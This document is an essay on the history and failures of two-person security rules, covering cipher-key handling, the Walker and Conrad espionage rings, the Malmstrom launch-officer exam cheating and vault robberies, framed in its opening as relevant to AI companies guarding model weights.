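# How two-person rules have failed in military and intelligence work, and what that predicts for AI companies

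## What a two-person rule requires and what it is meant to stop

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before anyone can reach a dangerous or secret thing, or carry out a dangerous act. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and to the keys of their cipher machines, banks to vaults, and drug makers to their stocks of opioids. The rules are meant to stop a lone insider who has passed the background checks, holds a valid badge and then decides to steal or sabotage what the badge gives access to. A second person is supposed to make that impossible, or at least hard to hide. But John Walker's spy ring copied US Navy cipher keys for years, Minuteman nuclear missiles reportedly had an unlock code of eight zeros, and many other safeguards existed in writing but did not work in practice. AI companies now apply similar rules to their model weights, the numbers that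 make up a trained model, so how the older rules failed now matters to them in practice.

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces two-person rules to commerce about a century before the Cold War, when popular accounts usually say they began. In 1855 a British railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks each, and kept the keys apart during the train journey so that nobody on board could open the safes. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended having two people present whenever a vault was opened or closed. By 1914 an Illinois safe-deposit company was telling the courts that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, one held by the customer and one by the company. The bankers were mostly worried about liability. If a customer claimed that something had vanished from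 a box, the company wanted to be able to show that its staff could not have opened it alone.

### The official terms

US officials use several names for rules of this kind, which are not interchangeable. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's classified computer and communications systems, defined most of these names in a 2015 glossary.

Two-person control means that at least two authorized people keep material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must be able to detect a wrong procedure and be familiar with the security requirements. The committee reserves the term for cipher material used in nuclear command. Two-person integrity is the corresponding system of storage and handling for other keying material, meaning the lists, cards or tapes that set a cipher machine for a given day. Anyone who holds a copy of this material can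 read the traffic. Two people must be present when someone opens the safe or touches the material, and the rest of the time, the safe's locks protect it.

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two cleared people must be present, within sight of each other, whenever anyone is working there. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1995) distinguishes this from two-person integrity, which requires two authorized people to take a direct part in handling COMSEC material, whether they are opening the container, moving the key, loading it into a machine or destroying it. A cleared technician reading a manual across the room counts as the second person in a no-lone zone, but not for two-person integrity.

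Under split knowledge, separate people or teams each keep one part of a secret, so that nobody knows all of it. They don't need to meet until the day they use it. Separation of duties, the term common in banking and computing, applies to a task. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, uses the term for any transaction that takes two or more people to complete, so that one person's work checks another's. In computing, the system divides a process into steps, assigns the steps to different roles, and stops any user from holding two of those roles at once. Each person can do their step alone, as when a clerk enters a payment and a manager releases it the next morning.

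All five are two-person rules in the broad sense, but a organization that has one of them does not thereby have the others.

### Four conditions

Together, the official texts require that both people be authorized and present, that each be able to recognize a wrong act, and that neither be able to do the job alone.

Authorization usually requires more than a security clearance. Pedersen writes that in Air Force nuclear work, each member of the pair needs specific training, a designation for the task, and certification under a personnel reliability program, which screens for things like mental stability and trustworthiness.

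The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) requires the two people to keep each other and the material in constant view whenever anyone handles it. The manual allows a video camera for a cipher machine that already has a key loaded, provided that the screen and the equipment both stay in constant view.

Competence is probably the easiest condition to skimp on, since an untrained second person costs less than a trained one. A 1979 Navy weapons document listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material but did not specify what the second man had to know. Later Air Force instructions require everyone who counts towards the pair in a no-lone zone to be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly. A similar dispute arose in civil aviation after March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, locked the captain out and flew the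 aircraft into the French Alps. Canada and the United States soon required a second person in the cockpit. European pilots objected that this person would often be a crew member who could not fly the plane and had not gone through a pilot's background checks, and many told the European regulator that the rule added more risk than it removed. In late 2016 the regulator proposed leaving the decision to the airlines. The pilots' objection had merit but was not decisive, because a flight attendant can let the captain back in, even if they may not recognize a fatal descent in time to stop it.

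The remaining requirement is that neither person can act alone. The bankers had already seen this fail. Each box had two locks and two keys, but their 1904 committee complained of attendants "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight."

### How the rule protects a cipher key

The Navy applies two-person integrity to Top Secret keying material from when a unit receives it until the unit destroys it. The custodian, called the account manager in the 2017 manual, receives, stores, issues and destroys the unit's keys, and has one or more alternates.

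Two people collect the key from the courier service and stay with it until they have locked it up. The safe's lock takes two combinations, A and B. The custodian and the alternates divide into two groups, one for each combination, and nobody may know both. The 1995 U.S. Air Force version called for two dial locks and required the unit to name in writing everyone with access to each lock.

The restriction also applies to maintenance. No one person may change both combinations or test both new ones. A locksmith may prepare the lock, but someone entitled to the combination has to choose the number and enter it. If one person learns both combinations, the unit must change them, count everything in the safe and report a security incident.

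Once the combination holders have opened the safe, any properly cleared person with access to the material may serve as the second person. Two people load the key into the cipher machine. If someone could still extract the key from the machine, the unit must either keep two people in sight of the equipment around the clock or secure it with a cage or metal bars and two approved locks. According to the Navy training text *Communications Security*, when the watch changes, the incoming supervisor and a witness count all the material together and both sign the inventory. After a key expires, two people destroy it, normally within 12 hours. The deadline is short because an old key can still decrypt any message that an adversary recorded while the key was in use.

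The rule has gaps, most of them deliberate. It does not cover keys marked Secret or lower unless a local or higher command adds them, and it does not cover tactical units operating in the field. The oddest gap is in how the combinations are stored. For emergencies, the unit keeps a written copy of each one, wrapped in aluminum foil inside its own sealed envelope. The U.S. Navy manual allows both envelopes to be kept in the same container with a single lock, so one person who can open it can reach both the A and B combinations. The remaining protection is a tamper-evident seal and an inspection at least once a month, which would expose a theft some time after it happened.

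### Equipment and habit

Pedersen distinguishes "engineered" from "human" ways of enforcing a two-person rule. Engineered enforcement uses hardware or software to block a person acting alone, as a safe with two combinations does. Human enforcement depends on people following a procedure, such as obeying a sign on the door of a no-lone zone, and one person can still walk past the sign when the crew is short-handed.

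Even so, equipment always depends on people's habits. In 1855, a thief named Edward Ager stole gold from a shipment going from London to Paris, although the locks worked. An accomplice inside the railway company gave him a wax impression of one key, and he made his own impression of the other, which an employee in Folkestone kept in an unlocked cupboard.

Software can shift the balance further towards equipment. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators separately make the same change on cloned copies of a system, and the change takes effect only if the two versions match. The researchers asked test users to plant any kind of back door, or hidden way in. No two users planted the same one, so the system caught them all. Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand would still get it through.

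Most computer systems use a less demanding rule, in which one person makes a change and another approves it. This again relies heavily on habit, since an approver can click without looking. Some systems drop the second person and keep a log. In the Navy's key-management computer, a single custodian may delete an electronic key without a witness, on the grounds that the software records who did it. Such a log can identify a culprit if somebody reads it, but it does not prevent the deletion.

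### Splitting a secret

Two-person rules for nuclear weapons added split knowledge, meaning that each person knows only part of a secret. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. According to a 1973 Sandia report, which Pedersen summarizes, crews set a new code by having one man enter half of it and another man enter the rest. In one five-digit design, both men saw the middle digit, and each saw two digits that the other did not.

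A split like this still makes guessing much easier for each man. An outsider guessing five decimal digits faces 100,000 possibilities, while either man, who already knows three of the digits, faces only 100.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that has no such leak, called a threshold scheme. It turns a secret into *n* shares, any *k* of which recover it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For *k* = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible height. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a recovery key for that system with a threshold scheme that requires at least five holders to cooperate. Spare shares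 prevent one holder's illness from locking everybody out, but they also give a thief more people to target.

### What the rule can and cannot stop

The clearest early statement of purpose was written about the locks on nuclear weapons. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, on permissive action links for nuclear weapons held by NATO forces. An attachment by Jerome Wiesner, chair of the President's Science Advisory Committee, gave the locks four aims: to guard against "an individual psychotic", to satisfy the legal and political requirements of US control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat, and to make a weapon useless to any organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

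A two-person rule directly addresses only the threat of a psychotic individual acting alone. Mutinous troops or a foreign army could easily find a second person, but they still couldn't use the weapon because nobody on site has the code.

The rule is strong against a lone thief, saboteur or person in a mental crisis. It also catches honest mistakes. A 1987 report on chemical shells for the Marines called for two people within view of each other, both to prevent tampering and so that each could watch the other for signs of poisoning.

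Two people acting together can defeat a two-person rule almost by definition. US government guidance on computer security, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion less likely. It also asks organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety may depend on an immediate response.

Coercion can defeat a two-person rule just as collusion can. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and an insider told the robbers who they were. Splitting the combination only meant that the robbers had to threaten two people instead of one. They poured a flammable liquid over both guards and left with three tons of gold.

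The rule also offers little protection against the organization that imposes it. If a missile crew receives a valid launch order and turns its keys together, the rule has worked as intended, whether or not the order was a good one. A Navy commanding officer may order any cipher safe opened in an emergency, though two people must witness it. The 1995 U.S. Air Force instruction allowed a headquarters office to waive two-person integrity for a unit, after which one approved person could handle Top Secret keys alone.

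## How Walker and Whitworth copied Navy cipher keys

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets, above all cipher keys, to the Soviet Union from 1967 or 1968 until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. According to *Decade of the Spy*, a US counterintelligence history, he joined the Navy in 1955, rose to chief warrant officer, held a Top Secret clearance for cryptographic work and retired in 1976. In the 1970s he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, who kept supplying keys until he retired in October 1983. Both men handled keys as part of their jobs.

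Stars and Stripes (1986) reported Walker's court testimony about his first sale. He testified that about three days after he decided to spy, he drove from Norfolk, Virginia, to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy with a copy of a Top Secret key list for the KL-47, a cipher machine.

### The path of a key

At Whitworth's 1986 trial, the prosecution wheeled a cipher machine into court, and Earl Clark, who had spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency (NSA), explained it to the jury. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Spy Case Jury Gets Look at Military Secrets Scrambler* described the machine as a box with plugs, dials and a slot for the daily key cards.

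The Soviets could intercept the enciphered messages by radio, but to read them they needed a working machine and the key for the day each message was sent. Prosecutors accused Whitworth of supplying the keys and the repair diagrams. Clark called the diagrams more valuable than the machine itself because a technician could use them to build a duplicate fairly quickly. For machines that used rotors (wired wheels that scramble the letters), the Soviets gave Walker a device for testing the wiring.

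The NSA designed the ciphers and produced the keys. An undated Navy course text, *Operations Billet Specialty*, describes how a central Navy office ran the system and kept its records, while two issuing offices distributed the material to units. There is no evidence that either man worked where the keys were printed or issued. Their opportunity began once a unit's custodian had signed for the keys. Whitworth was himself the custodian at several posts, responsible for protecting both the daily keys and the repair manuals.

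After that, the key stayed in a safe until the day it was to be used, went into the machine, and expired. The person responsible for it then had 72 hours to destroy it. According to *American Cryptology Book IV*, the NSA's history of the period, Walker, and later Whitworth, copied the cards during those 72 hours and then destroyed them. Every few months Walker left the copies at a dead drop, a hiding place where a Soviet officer could collect them without meeting him.

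Three days is far longer than anyone needs to photograph a few cards. Whitworth met Walker two to four times a year and each time handed over 25 to 50 rolls of film from a Minox miniature camera, or 50 to 200 rolls a year.

The NSA's history describes the operation as built around used keys for one machine, the KW-7, but it does not rule out that the men also copied keys before they came into force. A custodian holds those keys too, and a copy of one would have let the Soviets read messages on the day the Navy sent them. It is unclear how often either man copied keys in advance. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Walker Says Soviets Equipped Whitworth With a $10,000 Van*, Walker testified that the Soviets offered Whitworth $10,000 bonuses for enough material to cover a complete month, which suggests that his deliveries usually had gaps.

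### Why the inventory stayed correct

An auditor of keying material adds the items in the safe to those the unit has recorded as destroyed, and compares the total with what the issuing office sent. If a unit received 31 daily cards, destroyed 20 and still holds 11, the count balances even if the custodian photographed all 20 before destroying them.

More frequent checks or a second signature on the destruction record would not have helped, because the cards really had been destroyed. A witness who watched Walker destroy them and signed the form would have been telling the truth. A sealed package can show that someone opened it too early, but the day's card has to be taken out for use, and after that the seal can't show whether anyone copied it.

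A key differs from the gold and opioids that other two-person rules protect mainly in that someone can steal it by copying it, which leaves no shortage. To prevent this, two people have to stay with the key whenever it is out of the safe, from delivery to destruction, because a few unwatched minutes are enough to copy it.

Walker's son Michael, a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and another member of the ring, stole original documents instead of copying them. After his father's arrest, investigators found about 15 pounds of classified papers that Michael had hidden in his sleeping area to hand over at the next port call. The Navy had meant to destroy them, so a count of the papers as they went to be destroyed could have exposed him.

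Walker and Whitworth copied the keys, so nothing was missing, and the only sign of the thefts was that the Soviets knew too much. Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy collected the hints in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), an article that the CIA later released. Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests. From the early 1970s, Richard Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, saw signs that something was wrong and privately wondered whether the ciphers were compromised, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable ship movements.

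Smith thinks the NSA may have been slow to suspect procedures it had written, and that the cost of changing the ciphers worldwide made everyone more inclined to trust them. A change would not have shut the Soviets out for long anyway, because Walker and Whitworth would have received the new keys.

### How the FBI caught them

The FBI learned of the ring from Walker's former wife, Barbara, who had known about the spying almost from the start. She contacted the bureau in November 1984. She was an admitted alcoholic, and at first the FBI did nothing. Agents in Norfolk then took her more seriously and obtained Walker's personnel file. They could not understand the Navy jargon in it, so they asked the NSA's communications security staff for help. The staff concluded that if Walker was a spy, the country had a serious problem, because he had handled so many keys and machines.

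The FBI tapped Walker's phones. On the evening of May 19, 1985, he drove to a country road near Poolesville, Maryland, and left a package of classified papers by a telephone pole. Agents collected it as soon as he was out of sight and arrested him at his motel early the next morning.

Walker pleaded guilty and testified against Whitworth. Whitworth's lawyers disputed how much he had known about the buyer, but a jury convicted him in July 1986 and the judge sentenced him to 365 years. An appeals court upheld the sentence, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*.

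### Did Walker break a two-person rule?

The official sources, the NSA's history and Smith's article, mention no two-person requirement for storing, using or destroying these keys, though popular accounts often say that Walker beat one. The NSA's history describes a single "crypto security person" who had 72 hours to destroy an expired key, and identifies that person as Walker.

The most direct evidence on storage comes from a retired Navy cryptologist who signs himself Boyd, in a comment on a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005). Boyd recalls that cryptographic materials came to require two-person control after Walker's arrest, and that this led to the two-lock arrangement. He was writing twenty years after the arrest, and he had worked in the Navy's signals-intelligence branch, not in the fleet radio rooms where Walker served. Still, he had to work under the new rule and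 had no obvious reason to misdate it.

In June 1985, after the arrests, the Secretary of Defense set up the DoD Security Review Commission under Richard Stilwell, a retired Army general. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the commission's report, recommended "a general policy" that employees not work alone where Top Secret material was in use or in storage. The recommendation is further evidence that no department-wide rule of this kind already existed, though the Navy could have had a narrower rule for some of its keys. The commission left the Walker case out of its report because prosecutions were still pending.

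Smith's article contains the best evidence on the other side. He argues that the NSA's procedures for handling keys would have been adequate if everyone had followed them, but that in the Walker case "neither of these procedures were followed" (the other procedure was background investigation). Taken literally, this means that Walker broke existing rules. But in an earlier, longer version, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1989, Smith says instead that the procedures failed to work. Neither version specifies which rule Walker broke.

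There was probably no general two-person rule for these keys before 1985. A narrower requirement may have existed, most plausibly for destroying them, and Walker could have fully complied with it. None of these sources reports a forged signature on a destruction record. One account of the case mentions a forgery in 1967, but of a document that let Walker keep handling classified material.

### Heath's thesis

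Major Laura Heath of the US Army made the fullest case that the fault lay in the system. Heath's 2005 master's thesis covers the weaknesses of the Navy's Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried operational orders to ships at sea, during the period when Walker was stealing keys himself. Heath asked why the system was so defenseless against one sailor acting alone.

Her abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), gives four answers. Background investigations were cursory, often late, and reliant on hunches. Far too many people could reach the keys. The auditing methods could not detect illicit copying "even in theory." And responsibility for security was split among so many organizations that it left gaps. One reader of the full thesis was struck most by the last point. The NSA and the Navy kept so much from each other that warnings about weaknesses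 did not get through, and the people who screened sailors did not understand what those sailors would handle.

Heath and Smith disagree about whether good discipline would have been enough to protect the keys. Smith thought the written procedures were adequate. Heath argues that a unit could follow every accounting procedure perfectly and still have its keys compromised. Her argument is stronger, at least on auditing, because a careful person can copy a key and leave the count correct. Smith would be right only if the procedures of the time already required a second person to be present with the key, and he does not say that they did.

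Former Navy radiomen and technicians say Heath's thesis wrongly describes the fleet broadcast as running on the KW-7 rather than the KW-37. The KW-7 handled two-way teletype links between ships, or between a ship and the shore. The broadcast was one-way. A shore station enciphered it with one half of the KW-37 system, and ships deciphered it with the other half without acknowledging receipt. One critic, who had been trained to maintain both machines, said the mistake made him doubt the rest of her research.

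The error matters for estimating the damage, since a stolen KW-7 key would not have decrypted the fleet broadcast, but it matters much less for Heath's argument about security. The NSA's history lists keys for both machines among those the ring sold, and the key cards for both were equally easy to photograph. Two of the critics more or less agree with her. A technician who had operated both machines in the late 1960s wrote that the thesis was still on point about security, and a radioman with 21 years' service acknowledged that Heath may have correctly identified the weaknesses in key distribution.

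### How much damage they did

About a month after the arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, called the problem "bounded," but Smith writes that the Navy's first estimate did not last long.

The commonly quoted figure of a million messages comes from one man, Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior Soviet KGB officer who defected in the summer of 1985 and went back to the Soviet Union about three months later. He told the FBI that Walker's information had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. He also said that a high KGB official had called the information potentially "devastating" to the United States in a war. *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying* reports that John Martin, the Justice Department's head of internal security, included both statements in an affidavit for Whitworth's sentencing.

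Yurchenko had not worked on the operation. The KGB briefed him only after Walker's arrest, so that he could advise on how the Americans had found out. *Decade of the Spy* repeats the figure of a million messages as fact in one passage, but the NSA's historians write that nobody ever confirmed it. They think Soviet bureaucracy may have been too inefficient to exploit more than a fraction of what it had. Smith thinks the figure is too low, but he is counting the messages the Soviets could have read, and nobody knows how many they did read.

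Estimates of the harm are more reliable about the kind of information the Soviets gained. Rear Admiral William Studeman, a former director of naval intelligence, testified that the messages probably covered ship locations, operations, plans and intelligence data. The House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI Report* (1987) says the Soviets undoubtedly read many messages about submarine movements and tactics. Smith discounts the tactical value because many of the messages were probably months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them. He thinks the worst damage was that the Soviet Navy learned how far behind it was and where American weapons and sensors were heading.

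### The repairs

The Stilwell Commission made 63 unanimous recommendations in November 1985, most of them about choosing and monitoring people. It found that the Defense Department had no special eligibility criteria for people who handled cryptographic material, and that it formally monitored the trustworthiness and stability only of people with access to nuclear weapons. The commission proposed a "crypto-access" program for anyone with continuing access to cryptographic information in large quantities or for highly sensitive uses, and a reliability program modeled loosely on the nuclear one. It also wanted guards to be able to search briefcases at the gates of military installations. The heads of the department's components could allow exceptions to the ban on working alone near Top Secret material.

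The commission called the polygraph the one investigative tool that might have prevented or exposed the recent cases. Walter Deeley, the NSA's head of communications security, brought back a special clearance for cryptographic work that included a polygraph test. The House committee, however, thought the agencies relied too heavily on the polygraph, and it warned that they treated employees who had passed the test as an elite around whom precautions could be relaxed.

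Better screening at entry would not have caught Walker, because he had been in the Navy for about twelve years before he sold anything. Reinvestigation might have caught him, but the department was far behind on the checks it was supposed to repeat every five years for people with Top Secret clearances.

In 1986, Admiral Lyons wrote to the commanders of the Pacific Fleet that regulations and inspections alone would not solve the problem. He wanted officers to instill "a rededication to patriotism," Stars and Stripes (1986) reported. This was weak advice, since Whitworth had sat through the same drills on protecting the keys as other radiomen. Navy witnesses at his trial testified that the service ran these drills repeatedly, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Whitworth Knew He Was Aiding Soviets, Prosecutor Insists*.

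Two-person integrity dealt with the theft more directly. Boyd recalls that most safes for cryptographic material became a safe within a safe, with different people holding the outer and inner combinations. Someone with each combination had to be available at all times, which he calls "a scheduling nightmare." A radio room that runs around the clock in three watches needs at least six combination holders, two per watch, plus more to cover illness and leave.

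According to the NSA's history, Walker copied keys that were on their way to destruction, when the locks on the safe no longer protected them. A later U.S. Navy Reserve instruction requires the same two people to stay with the material from the time it leaves the drawer until they have destroyed it, and both then sign the card. Like Walker's, their signatures don't show whether anyone copied the keys. The protection comes from the second person, who is there the whole time and would see a camera.

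The other repair was to send fewer keys on paper. In over-the-air rekeying, a control station sends the new key by radio, enciphered under a key that the receiving machine already holds. The receiving machine deciphers the new key and stores it, so nobody there has a card to photograph. David Winters, who worked on the change, wrote in a comment on Schneier's 2005 post that "Walker" style threats ended because the new method replaced the old way of producing, distributing and handling keys.

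He overstates it a little, because somebody still has to load the first key into a machine, and the portable devices that do this hold keys themselves. A Navy guide for commanding officers, the *EKMS for COs Handbook*, has separate sections on over-the-air rekeying and on these loading devices. The U.S. Navy's policy for the electronic system, *EKMS-1B*, still has to cover physical keying material. Radiomen no longer handle most of the cards, because keys are delivered electronically, but the keys that remain on paper or tape are as easy to copy as they were in Walker's day.

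## Recruiting or coercing the second person

Two-person integrity would have put a second sailor next to Walker whenever he took a key out of the safe. That sailor would have protected the key only if their loyalty was independent of his. If Walker could choose, pay or frighten them, their signature would not have been an independent check.

As a rough illustration, suppose that one person in 1,000 would betray secrets on their own initiative, and that the unit pairs people at random. The chance that both members of a pair would do so is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

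Now suppose that a traitor can look for a partner. Each person he approaches agrees 10% of the time, reports him 30% of the time, and refuses but keeps quiet 60% of the time. After a silent refusal he simply asks someone else, and he goes on until somebody agrees or reports him. The chance that he gets an agreement first is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

The risk becomes 1/1,000 × 1/4, or one in 4,000, which is 250 times the risk with random pairs. The recruiter doesn't need many attempts, since his chance of success is 10% with one approach and almost 20% with three. The model assumes that far more people would agree to spy if a friend asked than would start spying on their own. This is plausible, because the friend already has a buyer and can show them the money.

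### Whom Walker asked

Walker approached at least four people.

| Person | Asked | Answer | Told the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Whitworth, Navy friend | 1974 | Agreed | Perhaps, in anonymous letters |
| Laura Walker Snyder, daughter | 1979 | Refused | March 1985 |
| Arthur Walker, brother | About 1980 | Agreed | Only when the FBI questioned him |
| Michael Walker, son | About August 1983 | Agreed | Only after his father's arrest |

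Walker chose his recruits carefully. *Decade of the Spy* reports that he met Whitworth in 1970 and assessed him before asking him, in a San Diego restaurant, to help sell classified information. Walker told him the buyers were criminals, and Whitworth learned only later that the buyer was the KGB. Arthur, a retired Navy officer, had serious money problems. Walker urged him to find work with a defense contractor, and Arthur handed over two documents for $12,000. Michael wanted money and his father's approval.

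Laura was an Army communications operator at Fort Polk, Louisiana, when her father tried to recruit her as a spy, according to the 1985 press report *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards*. ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022) recounts that she told the FBI on March 7, 1985, that he had asked her for Army secrets and codes and that she had refused. That was about six years after he approached her, and her mother, Barbara, had already gone to the FBI.

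Barbara's report, which ended the ring, came from the family, not from a workplace. She did not know that Michael was involved, and she later said on television that she would have taken the secret to the grave if she had, according to FBI Studies (2015). Whitworth may have tried to report the ring too. Prosecutors said that he wrote the remorseful letters the FBI received from someone signing himself "RUS", according to the 1986 press account *Spy Ring*. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a partner agrees and later has second thoughts.

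Three of Walker's four candidates agreed. At a true rate of 10%, a recruiter would get at least three agreements out of four only about once in 270 tries, so 10% is much too low for someone who picks his friends and relatives. Nobody reported Walker promptly, but this is weaker evidence about the 30% reporting rate, because at that rate four approaches would go unreported about 24% of the time. If Laura's late statement counts as a report, the formula gives 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and the risk rises to about one in 1,300.

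Walker's case is unusual, however. A recruiter whose first candidate reports him to the FBI never builds a ring, so the known rings overstate how often recruitment works. *Decade of the Spy* counts more than 60 Americans whom US counterintelligence arrested or neutralized in the 1980s, and says that most of the new spies worked alone, apart from the Walker and Conrad rings.

Some people do report attempts to recruit them, so a recruiter can't be sure that a yes is genuine. In 1968 Edward Wine, a Navy sonar technician, arranged for a civilian associate to pass submarine secrets to the Soviets, but the associate told the FBI. In 1983 a student whom the FBI code-named "Birg" reported an approach by a Soviet physicist at the United Nations, then pretended to cooperate for three years until the FBI arrested the physicist.

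### The Conrad ring

The ring around Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant in West Germany, is more relevant to two-person rules because several of its members worked in the same office, the war plans section of the 8th Infantry Division. Conrad's boss, Zoltan Szabo, had been selling secrets to Hungary since 1971. According to *Clyde Conrad arrested for espionage, August 23, 1988* (Quinn, 2013), Szabo needed someone on the inside to carry on after he retired, and in 1975 he asked Conrad whether he wanted to earn extra money. Conrad had access to a vault of classified documents and the keys to a photocopier for classified material. Over the next eleven years, couriers delivered more than 30,000 documents to Hungary and Czechoslovakia, including NATO's war plans.

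Conrad then looked for recruits among young enlisted soldiers who needed money and had already shown they would break Army rules (Camp, 2019, *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*). He started with small favors. He had Sergeant Roderick Ramsay photograph people he was meeting and carry cash across a border, and only later asked him to steal documents. Ramsay, who became responsible for all the section's classified documents, recruited more soldiers without telling Conrad. He considered drug use the main qualification, according to the US government security page *Ramsay Recruited Drug Users*. One of his recruits, Jeffrey Gregory, admitted filling a flight bag with 20 pounds of classified papers (ClearanceJobs, 2022, *Failed Polygraph Exposed U.S. Army and NATO War Plans Exchanged for Pot*).

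Conrad also approached at least four coworkers about an illegal way to make money, and none of them reported him. One told investigators, "I just figured that Old Clyde had something going." He apparently took it for one of the rackets common in the Army at the time. A recruiter who starts with small requests can find out who is willing before he says anything that a loyal colleague would recognize as espionage, so the 30% reporting rate is probably too high for a careful recruiter.

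The CIA learned around 1979 that Moscow had the war plans. Army investigators identified Conrad in 1986 by matching suspects to a profile, and German police arrested him in August 1988.

### More access, not a way around the rule

There is no evidence that either ring recruited anyone to defeat a two-person rule. Walker recruited Whitworth because he would lose his access to cipher keys when he left the Navy, and he recruited Arthur and Michael for the documents they could get. Szabo recruited Conrad as his successor. After Conrad retired, the ring recruited Kelly Warren, a soldier at division headquarters, to keep the documents coming.

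Still, if the Army had required two people to open the vault, the Conrad ring could sometimes have supplied both, because Szabo and Conrad worked in the same section, as Conrad and Ramsay did later. Walker's recruits were scattered across ships, shore stations and a contractor's office. A two-person rule at any of those places would probably have paired the spy with an outsider, and Walker would have needed to recruit a second person at each one.

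### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

Experience at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana gives some idea of whether paired officers report each other. At each launch control center there, a crew of two controls Minuteman nuclear missiles. The Week's *The Air Force still doesn't get it* notes that the Air Force's reliability program requires crew members to inform on their friends.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at the base had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Agents investigating illegal drugs had found test material on officers' phones. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the officers had been texting each other answers to exams on emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles. One text included a photo of a classified answer. The "librarians" of the title were four junior officers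 who handled many of the texts.

The cheating went on from November 2011 to November 2013. In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), officials said that investigators had implicated 100 of the roughly 200 launch officers at the base and had cleared nine of those 100. The main investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of the 79 officers had sent or received answers, three had asked for them without success, and five had only known about the cheating and kept quiet.

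Over those two years, apparently nobody reported anyone. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said, "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different." With 91 of about 200 officers implicated, random pairing would have put two of them together in about a fifth of the crews. The real share may well have been higher, since crew commanders were under pressure to help their deputies with the tests.

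*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) summarizes the official investigation, whose findings include that pressure. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that anything short of 100% would hurt their careers. The young crews had few mid-ranking officers to guide them and were loyal to each other and not to their leaders. The investigators also saw a conflict between the Air Force's official value of "integrity first" and the crews' own rule, "never leave a wingman behind."

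Many officers also thought their superiors already knew. In the investigators' survey, 60.2% agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The investigators concluded that no commander had known about the specific cheating, but an officer who thinks his commanders already know has little reason to report a friend.

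The Air Force said it found no cheating at its other two missile bases. It looked less closely there than at Malmstrom, where it had evidence from phones, and mostly asked crews whether they knew of any cheating. Michigan Public (2014) reported that former officers told NPR there was also cheating at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

Malmstrom shows that a formal duty to report friends can fail completely for offenses that colleagues consider minor, and Conrad began with requests that seemed minor. The case does not show that launch officers would protect a spy, because sharing test answers is much less serious than stealing secrets. The officers could easily have thought the cheating harmless. The general in charge said that none of them needed the answers to pass, and when the Air Force retested its launch officers, 97 of the first 100 passed (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated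 in cheating probe*).

### Coercion

Two loyal people can also both give in if someone threatens them, as the robbers did at Brink's-Mat. An insider had given the robbers a key to the front door and details of the alarm.

The December 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast took more planning. According to Pedersen, armed groups took over the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan, who both had vault keys. The robbers held Ward's family and kidnapped McMullan's wife. The next day both men went to work as usual, waited until their colleagues had left at six, and let the robbers in. The gang took £26.5 million. Anyone watching either man would have seen an authorized official with his own key.

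Coercion is less reliable when the victim has time to get help. In 1977 Hungarian intelligence officers approached Janos Szmolka, a US Army warrant officer, while he was visiting his mother in Hungary, and implied that his relatives there might suffer. Szmolka reported the officers to Army intelligence and became a double agent. The two bank officials had only one night and a working day, and their families' lives were at stake.

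### Rotation and separate units

The usual defense against collusion is to rotate the pairs, so that a traitor can't count on having the same partner every day. Under the assumed figures, a traitor who needs two recruits has a 25% × 25%, or about 6%, chance of getting both to agree before anyone reports the approach. Needing the second recruit lowers the risk from one in 4,000 to one in 16,000.

Rotating staff works best when the traitor needs regular access, as Walker did because the keys kept changing. Someone who wants to copy a single lasting secret needs only one shift with one willing partner, so rotation only delays him. It also introduces him to more people he might recruit. Managers also dislike moving experienced staff. Conrad spent most of his career in the same division, and many of his supervisors used their influence to keep him in his post.

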